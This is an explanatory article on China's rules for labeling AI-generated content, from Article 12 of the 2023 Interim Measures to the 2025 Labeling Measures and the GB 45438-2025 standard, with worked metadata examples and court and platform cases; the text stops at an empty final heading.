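# Labeling duties in China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

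## What Article 12 requires and whom it binds

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures) are a Chinese regulation on services that generate text, images, audio, video and similar content for the public. They took effect on 15 August 2023. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, call them the world's first legally binding instrument aimed specifically at generative AI. Most of the 24 articles deal with matters such as unlawful content, training data and users' personal information. Article 12 covers labeling, meaning notices or hidden marks that identify content as machine-made. It is one sentence long and takes its substance from an older regulation, the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Those provisions have applied since 10 January 2023 to services that generate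 or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' neutral term for a range of technologies that includes those behind deepfakes.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the seven agencies that issued the Interim Measures. The other six were the National Development and Reform Commission, the National Radio and Television Administration, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It adopted the text on 23 May, according to the order that opens the CAC's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The order is dated 10 July, and the Measures were published on 13 July.

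### Who counts as a provider

Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer content-generating services to the public in mainland China. Where the state has separate rules for news, film or artistic work, those rules prevail. Companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) noted in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that this exemption eased the worries of many companies that wanted to connect generative AI to their internal work. A company that uses the technology only in this way does not have to label content under Article 12.

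Who counts as "the public" is less clear. 陈 (2023), of the law firm Dacheng, wrote in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》的五大要点解读* that lawyers disagreed. Some held that the term excludes business customers, and others that it includes an open-ended group of businesses. 陈 preferred to exclude services sold to specific companies but expected the question to be settled in practice.

Article 22 defines a provider as an organization or individual that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. The definition covers firms that have never trained a model. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (Pi, 2024) gives the example of a company that builds ChatGPT into its own public app through OpenAI's interface, which makes it a provider with all of a provider's duties. In February 2024, the Guangzhou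 Internet Court likewise applied the Interim Measures to the operator of an image service. A third party had trained the model, according to The Fashion Law's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform*.

Pi objects that the single word "provider" hides differences between companies that the Deep Synthesis Provisions had recognized. Those provisions separate service providers from "technical supporters", who supply the technology behind someone else's service. If one company sells access to an image model and another builds a greeting-card app on it, Article 22 arguably makes both of them providers, so Article 12 binds both. But the labeling articles of the Deep Synthesis Provisions address only service providers, and the model company could describe itself as the app's technical supporter. The model company is best placed to put a hidden mark in each file,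 and the app company controls what the customer sees, but neither regulation divides the labeling work between them.

The Measures also apply to foreign services. Under Article 20, when a service offered from abroad does not comply, the CAC must notify the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures". 段 and colleagues took this to mean mainly that the authorities may block access to the website or app. They added that a domestic company that embeds a foreign service in its own product must itself comply.

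### One sentence and a cross-reference

Article 12 is a single sentence requiring providers to label images, videos and other generated content in accordance with an older regulation, the Deep Synthesis Provisions (title shortened here). It prescribes no wording, size, position or file format, and it does not distinguish visible labels from hidden ones. The official question-and-answer text on the Interim Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, restates the sentence and offers no further guidance.

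Article 16 of the April draft had almost the same sentence. In the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Translation*, providers were to "mark generated images, videos, and other content" under the same provisions. The only change in the final Chinese text is that the word for "generated" comes a few characters later. The agencies kept this duty while loosening many others. They dropped a demand that all output be true and accurate, a three-month deadline for retraining models that had produced forbidden content, and a duty to verify users' identities. They also narrowed the scope of the measures, so the labeling duty binds fewer people than it might have. The draft had named research and development alongside use, and had no exemption for work that never reaches the public.

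### The provisions behind the reference

Three articles of the Deep Synthesis Provisions contain the labeling rules. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes an English text under the title *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

Article 16 imposes the broader duty. Service providers must use technical means to add a mark to everything that users generate or edit with the service, including harmless or obviously artificial content. The mark must not interfere with use, and providers must also keep logs as other laws require. The final article does not state what the mark is for, but an earlier draft did. In the January 2022 version, which Creemers (2022) translated into English in *Translation*, the mark and the logs were to ensure that a provider could recognize and trace its own output after publication.

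Article 17 is narrower and more demanding. Where a listed service "might cause confusion or mislead the public", the provider must put a conspicuous label in a reasonable place on the content, so that the public learns of its synthetic origin. The list has five entries:

1. services that imitate a natural person in generating or editing text, such as automated conversation and writing;
2. services that generate speech, including imitated voices, or that edit a voice enough to change a person's identifying features;
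3. services that generate images or video of people, such as face generation, face swapping and the manipulation of expressions or gestures, or that significantly change identifying features;
4. services that generate or edit realistic immersive scenes;
5. other services that generate information content or significantly alter it.

AGORA's English text has "virtual persons" in the third entry. The word "virtual" was in the 2022 draft but is not in the final Chinese text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), so the entry covers pictures of real people.

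Providers of deep synthesis services outside this group have a much lighter duty under the second paragraph of Article 17. They must offer a function for adding a conspicuous label and tell users that they may use it, but users decide whether to add the label.

It is not obvious how the two paragraphs fit together. The fifth entry on the list is so broad that it covers practically every generative AI service. If being on the list were enough to require a label, the second paragraph would apply only to light editing, such as sharpening a photograph. The condition about confusion must therefore usually determine which paragraph applies, and a listed service whose output is unlikely to mislead anyone would fall under the second paragraph's lighter rules. That condition was added late, as the 2022 draft would have required a conspicuous label on the output of every listed service, whether or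 not it could deceive.

Article 18 bars any organization or individual from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of mark. It is the only one of the three articles that binds users and other outsiders as well as providers. Zou and Zhang observe that users have little other responsibility for labels.

Chinese regulators have since named the two kinds of mark explicit and implicit labels. The Labeling Measures, which four agencies issued in March 2025 and which took effect on 1 September 2025, define both terms; the Chinese text is in *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*. An explicit label is a notice in text, sound, graphics or a similar form, placed in the content or the interface, that a user can clearly perceive. An implicit label is a mark added to the file's data by technical means and not readily noticed by users. The Labeling Measures tie explicit labels to the first paragraph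 of Article 17 and implicit labels to Article 16. In 2023 this was a sensible reading of the text but not the only one, because Article 16 requires a mark that does not interfere with use, and a small logo in the corner of a picture could meet that requirement as well as hidden data could.

### Does the duty cover text?

Article 12 names images and video, then adds "other generated content". It does not mention audio or text, although text comes first in Article 2's list of outputs. Duan, Cai and Zou (2023) pointed out in *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the draft did not expressly require labels on generated text, although the Deep Synthesis Provisions did. The final version does not expressly require them either.

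Article 12 names only images and video, but it is better read as covering text too. The Chinese sentence closes its examples with 等 (*deng*, "and the like"), which leaves the list open, and Article 22 defines generative AI partly by its ability to produce text. Article 12 also refers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, whose Article 17 lists conversation and writing services first among its five entries. The argument for a narrower reading is that the drafters listed text in Article 2 and could easily have listed it again in Article 12.

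The narrow reading of Article 12 would have made little practical difference, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions apply in their own right. Duan and colleagues noted that generative AI is by definition a deep synthesis technology, so a company with a public chatbot had to follow Article 17 of those provisions however Article 12 was read. At most, the narrow reading would have changed which regulation the company had broken. Article 4 of the later Labeling Measures expressly covers text.

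### When is a visible label compulsory?

Neither regulation defines what might confuse or mislead the public. Zou and Zhang note this gap and warn, citing other Chinese scholars, that a broad interpretation could affect everyday uses of generative AI.

People may falsely believe that an event took place or that a person spoke, or they may believe that a human being wrote or drew something that a machine produced. The list in Article 17, which includes voices, faces and identifying features, relates more to the first kind of mistake. The article's stated purpose relates more to the second, because the label must alert the public to the content's synthetic origin, whether or not the content is false.

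A realistic face swap is an easy case because the third entry names face swaps and the video misleads under either reading. The user who ordered the swap knows what it is, but the test concerns the public, who see the video later without that knowledge. The provider must put a conspicuous label on the video and add the Article 16 mark.

It is harder to say whether a chatbot answer needs a visible label. Automated conversation is in the first entry, but someone who types a question into a chatbot app is unlikely to be confused about who is replying. If only that moment counted, the provider could argue that no visible label was due. That argument is weaker once the user pastes the answer into a forum or a school essay, where it looks like any other prose. Because Article 17 refers to the public and places the label on the content, a cautious provider in 2023 had reason to label the answer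 itself. The Labeling Measures have since allowed a prominent notice in the interface or beside the text instead. A customer-service bot with a human name and manner needs a label under either reading.

The two readings of "confusion" lead to different duties for an obviously stylized drawing, such as a cartoon fox in a spacesuit. If confusion means only confusion about facts, the provider need only add the Article 16 mark and offer users an optional labeling function, because nobody will take the fox for a real animal. If it also includes confusion about authorship, the provider must add a visible label, because the drawing may well pass for an illustrator's work.

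The Guangzhou case offers a little evidence for the stricter view. The disputed pictures showed Ultraman, a fictional superhero few viewers would mistake for a living person. According to KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the court held that the provider had failed to exercise reasonable care and so violated the Interim Measures. In The Fashion Law's account, a provider's duties include marking output as made by AI rather than humans to protect the public's right to information, which is a concern with authorship. But according to the summary in Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement*, the court kept the condition that the content may cause confusion and did not explain how to apply it. The dispute was also about copyright, so the ruling is a weak guide to what labeling the CAC would require for a picture of a cartoon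 fox.

### What remained open in August 2023

The regulations did not explain how to carry out these duties. They required a "conspicuous" label in a "reasonable" position but set no minimum size and did not say which positions qualified. The 2022 draft was more specific about position. It called for a label near the source note in text, a spoken notice or something similar in audio, and a label in a prominent spot in images and video. The final version replaced all of this with one general phrase. For the Article 16 mark, the agencies did not choose between file metadata and a digital watermark in the content itself, and they set no common format, so one company's software might not be able to read another company's mark.

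The scheme placed few duties on platforms that carry other people's content. The 2022 draft would have made a deep synthesis provider that found content without its required conspicuous label stop spreading it until someone added the label. The final text omits that duty. App stores must check whether a deep synthesis app has completed its security assessment and filing, but Articles 16 to 18 do not require a short-video app to look for labels on clips that its users made elsewhere. If someone removes a label before a clip reaches the platform, Article 18 holds that person responsible and imposes no duty on the platform.

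On 25 August 2023, ten days after Article 12 took effect, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released a non-binding practice guide on labeling methods, as Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023) reported.

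## How a label is made, from the 2023 guide to the 2025 standard

The 2023 practice guide was the first technical interpretation of Article 12. It called for up to three marks on the same piece of content: a notice that people can read, a hidden digital watermark, and a short record in the file metadata. The Labeling Measures and GB 45438-2025 later made the metadata record mandatory, set rules for the notice and left the watermark optional.

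### The 2023 practice guide

According to Inside Privacy, a chatbot provider following the guide would either keep a line such as "Generated by AI" on display below the output or the input box, or spread faint text evenly across the background, for example at 90% transparency. Images and videos needed a notice in the picture, preferably in a corner, that was at least 20 pixels high or filled at least 0.3% of the screen. If a service switched from a human agent to a machine and customers might not realize it, the provider was supposed to announce the change in text or speech.

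The guide also called for watermarks in images, video and audio. Such a watermark consists of changes too slight to notice, either in the pixels and sound samples themselves or in the frequencies that make up a picture or recording. It had to contain at least the provider's name, and the provider needed a tool that could read it. Coverage thresholds ensured that a large enough excerpt would contain the whole watermark:

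- in an image, any area larger than half the picture and at least 384×384 pixels;
- in a video, any continuous five seconds;
- in audio, any continuous ten seconds.

These thresholds applied to the original file, and did not specify how much compression or editing a watermark had to survive.

The metadata record had the heading "AIGC", for AI-generated content, and three fields: ServiceProvider, Time and ContentID. Article 16 had required only a mark. The guide called for both a watermark and metadata, but providers could still choose another method.

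### What the Labeling Measures made compulsory

Article 5 of the Labeling Measures applies Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which requires a mark on all output. Providers must now add an implicit label to the file metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a content number. The same article encourages watermarks but does not require them. The CAC explained in a question-and-answer text, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden marks in text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

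Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, acknowledged that the industry regards watermarks as robust, but wrote that they demand more technical skill than many small and medium-sized platforms have. His article is translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026).

Article 4 sets out how the first paragraph of Article 17, on content that might mislead the public, applies to each medium. Providers can label text and audio either in the content or with a prominent notice in the interface. An image must have the label in the picture itself. For video, the Chinese text requires a label on the opening frame "and" around the player, while Geopolitechs' translation has "or".

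If a service lets users download, copy or export content, the resulting files must contain an explicit label. Otherwise, a document saved from a chat would lack the notice shown above the chat window. It is less clear how the rule applies to text copied to the clipboard, which is not a file, because Article 4 mentions copying but requires the label in the "file".

Article 9 lets a provider supply output without an explicit label if the user asks for it and the user agreement sets out the user's labeling duties and responsibility for how the content is used. The provider must then log who received the content and keep the logs for at least six months. The English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) omits the requirement to record recipients. Article 8 requires every provider to explain its labeling methods and styles in the user agreement and to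 prompt users to read this explanation.

The exception covers only the explicit label. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review of the first ten months, notes that the metadata must stay in the file. OCPL also found that companies had built Article 9 into their products. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina puts a visible mark on free users' output and gives paying users files without one. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, offers an unmarked option alongside an explanation of the rules. Article 9 refers to a request by the user, and buying a subscription may not count as one.

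### Visible labels under GB 45438-2025

The exact form of a label comes from GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). Article 11 of the Labeling Measures requires providers to follow mandatory national standards. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that the prefix "GB" marks a mandatory standard and "GB/T" a recommended one.

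A written or spoken label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, along with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesized") or both. "AI生成" is therefore enough. Read literally, the rule excludes an English notice such as "AI generated", because it contains neither 生成 nor 合成. The other rules vary by medium.

| Medium | Form | Position and duration | Size or clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Written notice, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Clear font and color |
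| Image | Written notice | Edge or corner | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice or a set rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Written notice | Edge or corner of the opening frame, for at least two seconds; repeats later are optional | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Virtual scene | Written notice | Edge or corner of the opening frame; repeats later are optional | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
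| Chat or other interface | Written notice | Always on display, near the content or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Clear font and color |

The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu wrote that it suits clips too short for a spoken notice. Only listeners who already know what the rhythm means will understand it. Yu also compared the corner mark for text to the "TM" beside a trademark.

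For voice assistants, customer-service lines and navigation systems, the standard defines the beginning and end of the audio as the beginning and end of each round of interaction. A navigation app can avoid repeating an audible label by keeping a notice on the screen, but a speaker without a screen cannot.

### Does every generated picture now need a visible label?

Appendix B of the standard lists typical situations for explicit labels. It repeats the kinds of service in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions and adds text-to-image, music, text-to-video and image-to-video services. Before the standard, the only entry in Article 17 that could apply to a general image generator was the catch-all at the end. Now that the standard names such services, their providers will find it harder to argue that the duty is meant only for face swaps and cloned voices.

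The "might mislead" condition still applies. In Chinese, the appendix's opening line covers only those uses of the listed services that may confuse or mislead the public, though Geopolitechs' English version can suggest that all the listed services are misleading by nature. The appendix is also "informative", meaning it illustrates the rules without adding to them, and Article 4 of the Labeling Measures still depends on Article 17.

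Two outside commentaries, Inside Privacy (2025) and OCPL, also describe the visible label as a duty for content that could mislead or confuse the public. The provider of the cartoon fox in a spacesuit can therefore still argue that its picture needs no visible label, though a list that names its type of service now counts against that argument.

Companies may prefer to label everything because that is simpler than judging each picture. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a technical manual for business customers, goes further than the rules by stating that all AI-generated content must have both visible and invisible identifiers.

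### The metadata string

The implicit label is a line of text in a fixed format, which the standard sets out in a binding appendix. Under the heading "AIGC" it has seven fields:

- **Label** is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be and 3 if it is suspected to be. Providers write 1, and the other two values are for platforms.
- **ContentProducer** is the provider's name or code.
- **ProduceID** is the provider's unique number for the item.
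- **ReservedCode1** can hold information that the provider uses to protect the content and label against tampering.
- **ContentPropagator** is the name or code of the platform that distributes the content.
- **PropagateID** is that platform's unique number for the item.
- **ReservedCode2** gives the platform the same option as ReservedCode1 gives the provider.

The provider first writes the label before any platform is involved, so it copies its own code and number into the two platform fields. A file may contain only one such label.

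The values should consist mainly of basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. A Chinese company name does not fit that range, so a code is more practical. TC260 had rules for such codes ready on 14 March 2025, the day the CAC released the Labeling Measures. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert recorded their adoption in *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025).

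Alibaba Cloud's manual shows how to build a company's 27-character code. The code starts with 00 for the version of the coding rules, 1 for an organization, and another 1 to show that the next 18 characters are the company's Unified Social Credit Code, its official registration number. The next digit is 1 for a generation service or 2 for a distribution service, and the last four characters identify the service or model.

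### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a video service for a realistic street scene and receives a 1920×1080 video. It could pass for real footage, so it needs an explicit label. The text must be at least 54 pixels high, which is 5% of the video's shorter side. The provider puts "AI生成" in the lower right corner for at least the first two seconds at normal speed, which is 50 frames at 25 frames a second. An upright 1080×1920 version needs the same text height, while a 3840×2160 version needs 108 pixels.

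Labels can easily fall short of these figures. Alibaba Cloud's sample settings for a video notice use font size 32, and the maximum is 72. If the unit is pixels, size 32 is too small for this video, and even size 72 is too small for the 3840×2160 version.

The provider then writes the implicit label. With an invented company code and content number, and with the optional reserved fields empty, it looks like this:

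```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"001191110108MA0EXAMPLE10001",
"ProduceID":"V20260901-000042",
"ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"001191110108MA0EXAMPLE10001",
"PropagateID":"V20260901-000042",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

If the user obtains a clean copy under Article 9, the 54-pixel notice is removed but the string stays the same. The string has no field recording that the provider omitted the visible label, so the omission is recorded only in the provider's logs.

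Under the 2023 practice guide, a notice 20 pixels high would have been enough for the same video. The alternative measure, 0.3% of the screen, is an area of about 6,200 pixels, roughly that of eight Chinese characters 28 pixels high. The visible text is now much larger, and its wording and position are fixed. The metadata record has grown from three fields to seven but no longer has one for time. A provider that wants the file to show when it made the video must put the date in the content number, as in the example.

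The main loss between the 2023 guide and the 2025 standard is the hidden watermark. If someone cuts the first two seconds from a video labeled under the new standard and saves the rest with software that discards metadata, the remaining video may have no label. A provider following the 2023 guide would have put a complete watermark in every five seconds of the original, so the shortened video might still have been traceable. The new standard also lacks the 2023 guide's notice for a switch from a human agent to a machine.

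The 2023 guide was voluntary, however, and it is unclear how many providers used its watermarks. The 2025 rules are less technically demanding, but they bind every provider.

### How labels get lost

Metadata is stored beside the picture or sound, so software can drop it without changing either. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata. OCPL lists format conversion, re-export from editing software and uploading to another platform as other ways to lose it, and a user can do any of this without meaning to hide anything.

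Text can lose its label even more easily, because an answer pasted into a web form has no file to hold metadata. Yu wrote that in the first four months, major generation services labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and gave users more than 1 billion files containing labels. If the two counts are comparable, fewer than one in a hundred labeled items left the service as a file.

Watermarks survive some of this treatment because they are part of the content, but OCPL notes that strong compression can destroy them, as can AI tools that rebuild an image while keeping its appearance. A compulsory watermark would have made accidental loss rarer, but it would not have stopped a determined user from removing the label.

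### What the reserved fields can prove

The reserved fields address tampering with a label that is still there. In the standard's example, the provider applies a hash algorithm to the metadata, describes this as a digital signature and stores the result in ReservedCode1. A hash algorithm turns data of any length into a short code that changes when the data changes. A hash alone is weak protection, because anyone who alters the metadata can calculate a new one. A true digital signature is stronger, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The value in the example is 40 characters long, the length of a plain 160-bit hash.

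Alibaba Cloud suggests a hash based on the provider's code and the content number. Both are readable in the file and neither depends on what the video shows, so a forger could copy the entire label into an unrelated video and the hash would still match.

TC260 dealt with these weaknesses in a guide of 28 August 2025, which Digital Policy Alert summarizes in *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025). The guide covers digital signatures and two ways of tying a label to its content. One is a cryptographic hash of the content, which stops matching if the data it covers changes at all, even through ordinary recompression. The other is a content fingerprint, calculated from features of the picture or sound, which can tolerate small changes but matches less exactly.

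A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the label and, if the label is tied to the content, that the content still matches. It does not show that the label was true when the provider wrote it. If someone deletes the whole label, there is nothing left to check. An unlabeled video may be human-made, come from a service that ignores the rules, or have lost its label.

### TC260's other guides

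The guide on tampering was one of six that TC260 issued just before the rules took effect, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). Four of them explain where to put the metadata in text, image, audio and video files, so that one company's software can find another company's label. GB 45438-2025 does not specify these locations for each format. The image guide covers formats such as JPEG, PNG and GIF and includes sample code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* (2025) reports that the video guide does the same for MP4, MOV and four other formats.

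That agreement covers the Chinese system only. Meta, Apple, Google and others mark AI-generated images with a different metadata field, Digital Source Type, according to *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* by IPTC, which maintains the field. A provider that serves users in China and elsewhere may have to write both fields.

The sixth guide covers detecting AI-generated content that arrives without a label. The draft, outlined in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), recommended how to design and test detection tools for text, images, audio and video. OCPL considers the guidance vague and notes that no binding standard sets how accurately platforms must detect such content. Yu wrote in February 2026 that work would continue on watermarks, detection and recognizing implicit labels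 across platforms, and that new labeling guides would cover AI agents and digital virtual humans.

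## How platforms and users carry the label onward

A provider controls its labels only until a user takes the content elsewhere. During the National Day holiday of 2024, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder and chief executive of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, spread across Chinese social media. The fake Lei complained about traffic jams and holiday schedules, talked about gaming and hurled insults. The videos drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs. At the annual session of the National People's Congress the following spring, Lei complained about the abuse of face-swapping and voice imitation.

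The Deep Synthesis Provisions already required providers to label cloned voices that might mislead the public, but they did not require the apps that showed the clips to check for a label. The labeling requirement also doesn't help when no provider is involved, such as when someone runs a freely available voice model on a home computer.

Article 6 of the 2025 Labeling Measures addresses what platforms should do with content that arrives without its required label. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said that the drafters had given this question considerable attention.

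### Three levels of certainty

Under Article 6, a platform first checks the file metadata for an implicit label. If it finds none, it checks for a user declaration, and then relies on any traces of AI it detects. The result determines what the platform tells viewers in a prominent notice around the published content, and the value of the Label field defined in GB 45438-2025.

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Label value |
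|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No implicit label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | None | None |

In the first three cases, the platform must also write its own name or code and its own content number into the file.

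Suppose the user from the earlier example uploads the street-scene video with its metadata intact. The platform reads the value 1 and tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. It then fills in the two platform fields, which until now held copies of the provider's details. With an invented platform code and number, the string becomes:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"001191110108MA0EXAMPLE10001",
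"ProduceID":"V20260901-000042",
"ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"001191110108MA0CLIPAPP20001",
"PropagateID":"P20260902-007731",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The file now identifies both the service that made the video and the platform that published it. It has room for only one platform, however, so if someone downloads this copy and posts it on a second app, that app would presumably overwrite the first app's details.

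In a second upload, the user has saved the video with editing software that discards metadata, but declares the use of AI when posting. In its notice, the platform now states only that the video may be AI-generated, and it writes the value 2. It can add its own details but can no longer learn from the file which service made the video. The standard has no special value for an unknown producer.

In a third upload, the metadata is missing and the user declares nothing, but the words "AI生成" still appear in the corner for the first two seconds, so software that reads text in pictures can find them. The platform then marks the video as suspected AI-generated content and writes the value 3 in its metadata. Even a visible label that fully meets the standard's requirements leads only to this weakest notice. If the user has also cut those two seconds, the platform has to judge from the remaining picture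 and sound. It may find nothing, in which case the video appears without any notice.

Article 6 has a gap for content that moves between platforms. A file downloaded from one app may already contain the value 2 or 3. Neither value clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, so the file does not meet the requirement for the first level. The other two levels apply only if the platform finds no implicit label, and the file already has one. Carrying over the earlier value would be sensible, but the text does not provide for it.

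Article 6 also covers content that a provider may leave without a visible label, because it applies whether or not the content might mislead the public. If a user posts the cartoon fox in a spacesuit with its implicit label intact, the platform must tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated. The same rule applies to a copy supplied without a visible label under Article 9.

### False alarms and misses

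A mistake at the first level does the most damage because the platform then states outright that the content is AI-generated. Someone who wants to discredit genuine footage could copy an implicit label into it, and a platform that checks only whether the label is present would mark the footage as AI-generated. The Label field also has no value for a genuine video retouched with an AI tool. If the tool writes the value 1, viewers get the same notice as for a wholly invented scene.

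At the second level, the platform relies on users, who may declare AI use after a trivial edit out of caution or dishonestly declare nothing. At the third, it relies on detection software, which can miss AI output or flag human work. OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work* (2026), a machine-written summary in its incident monitor, describes Chinese detection systems that mistook human-written academic papers and real personal videos for AI output. Some people faced academic penalties or lost access to digital services, and some changed their own work to get past the software. University checks on papers fall outside Article 6, but platforms face the same technical problem. The Labeling Measures set out no procedure for contesting a mistaken label.

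AI-generated text is especially easy for platforms to miss. In March 2025, police found that a man named Xu had used an app's AI feature to write a false story about a celebrity's gambling losses and posted it on several platforms. According to Geopolitechs, he received eight days of administrative detention. A pasted story like his has no file metadata to check, so the platform has to rely on the user's declaration or on detection.

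Large platforms began using both methods when the rules took effect. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the short-video app Douyin told creators to declare AI use and said it would detect and tag suspected AI content that they had not declared. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, gave users a three-step guide to tagging and reserved the right to add missing labels. Douyin had already required AI labels under its own rules in 2023, two years before the law obliged it to check for them.

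Platforms differ in their ability to detect AI-generated content, which gives users a way to evade detection. Shen Yulin of the Gansu provincial computing center told Xinhua in *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) that content that must carry a label on one platform may go undetected on another after a simple change of format.

### What users must do

Article 10 requires anyone who publishes AI-generated content on a platform to declare it and to use the platform's labeling function. This applies whether or not the content could mislead anyone. Platforms must provide the function and remind users to declare AI-generated content.

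Xinhua reported that Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated clip in August 2025 celebrating his "new Maybach". Acquaintances congratulated him, and some called to ask for loans. He actually drove a van worth less than a tenth as much. If he had posted the clip a month later, he would have had to declare that it was AI-generated.

The second paragraph of Article 10 bans maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels. It also bans supplying tools or services for doing so, and harming other people's rights through improper labeling, which could cover putting a false AI label on a rival's genuine video. The paragraph adds forgery and the supply of removal tools to what Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions bans, but it also adds the word "maliciously" without defining it. A user who loses metadata by taking a screenshot is therefore unlikely to breach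 the ban, though the duty to declare still applies.

Tools and services for removing AI labels are still sold despite the ban. In February 2026, Xinhua's reporters searched shopping and social media sites for phrases such as "AI mark removal" and found basic tools for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services costing thousands. Technical experts told them that people evading the labels had moved on from cropping to cleaning the metadata, converting the file repeatedly and then reposting it across platforms.

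In March 2026, a Beijing court ruled against a user who had posted AI-generated videos about a dead livestreaming host. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol and had been pressured to stream 15 hours a day. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the host's agency sued over the damage to its reputation and won an apology and compensation. The court held that the user had failed to label the videos and cite sources, and that people must check AI-generated material before publishing it. Because the videos were also false and damaging, the case does not settle whether a missing label alone would make a user liable to anyone.

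### Stricter rules for short videos

In March 2026 the CAC announced a plan to standardize labels on short videos. Yang (2026), in *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*, reports that the regulator blamed inconsistent labels across platforms for letting staged stories, disguised marketing and AI-generated content go unlabeled. Twelve platforms tried out the new system before the CAC extended it nationwide in May.

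Uploaders must now choose a label before publishing a short video, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The six choices are fictional or dramatized content, AI-generated content, marketing information, reposted content, personal opinion, and "no label required". The "no label required" option is for recordings of real life, and viewers do not see it. According to China Daily's *短视频内容标注* (2026), platforms must also check the labels on new videos and work through older ones in batches, adding or correcting labels as needed.

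The new step makes it harder to skip the declaration, but it does not fully match Article 6. An AI-generated advertisement that tells an invented story belongs in three of the six categories, but the order requires only one choice. If a platform accepts "marketing information" alone and the file has no metadata, viewers may never learn that AI was involved, even though Article 10 still obliges the user to declare it. The new label also states that a video contains AI-generated content, whereas Article 6 has the platform warn only that declared content may be AI-generated.

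Reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV tested all twelve trial platforms about a month after the order. Ten, including Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and Weibo, made them choose one of the six labels. The shopping platform JD and Baidu's publishing service Baijiahao let them post without choosing, according to CCTV News's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026). The test checked whether platforms required a label, which is much easier than ensuring that labels are accurate.

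Zhang (2026) describes a stricter version of the rules in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on the state-run site China.com.cn. Zhang writes that the major short-video platforms fully implemented the CAC's requirements on 14 June and would not distribute videos without proper labels. According to Zhang, an "AI生成" label must appear prominently within the first three seconds and measure at least 5% of the picture's width.

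The origin of these two figures is unconfirmed. Zhang cites no specific notice for them, and neither Xinhua nor CCTV mentions them in its report on the May order. No known CAC or platform notice contains them. They differ from the binding standard, which sets a two-second minimum and a text height of 5% of the shorter side.

For an upright 1080×1920 video, both percentages give 54 pixels because the width is the shorter side. For the 1920×1080 street scene, 5% of the width is 96 pixels, compared with 54 under the standard. The reported rule is therefore stricter only if it refers to the height of the text. If it refers to the width of the whole label, an "AI生成" label 54 pixels high already passes because it is roughly 150 pixels wide. Until a notice of the reported rule is found, the standard is the safer guide.

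### What the enforcement figures count

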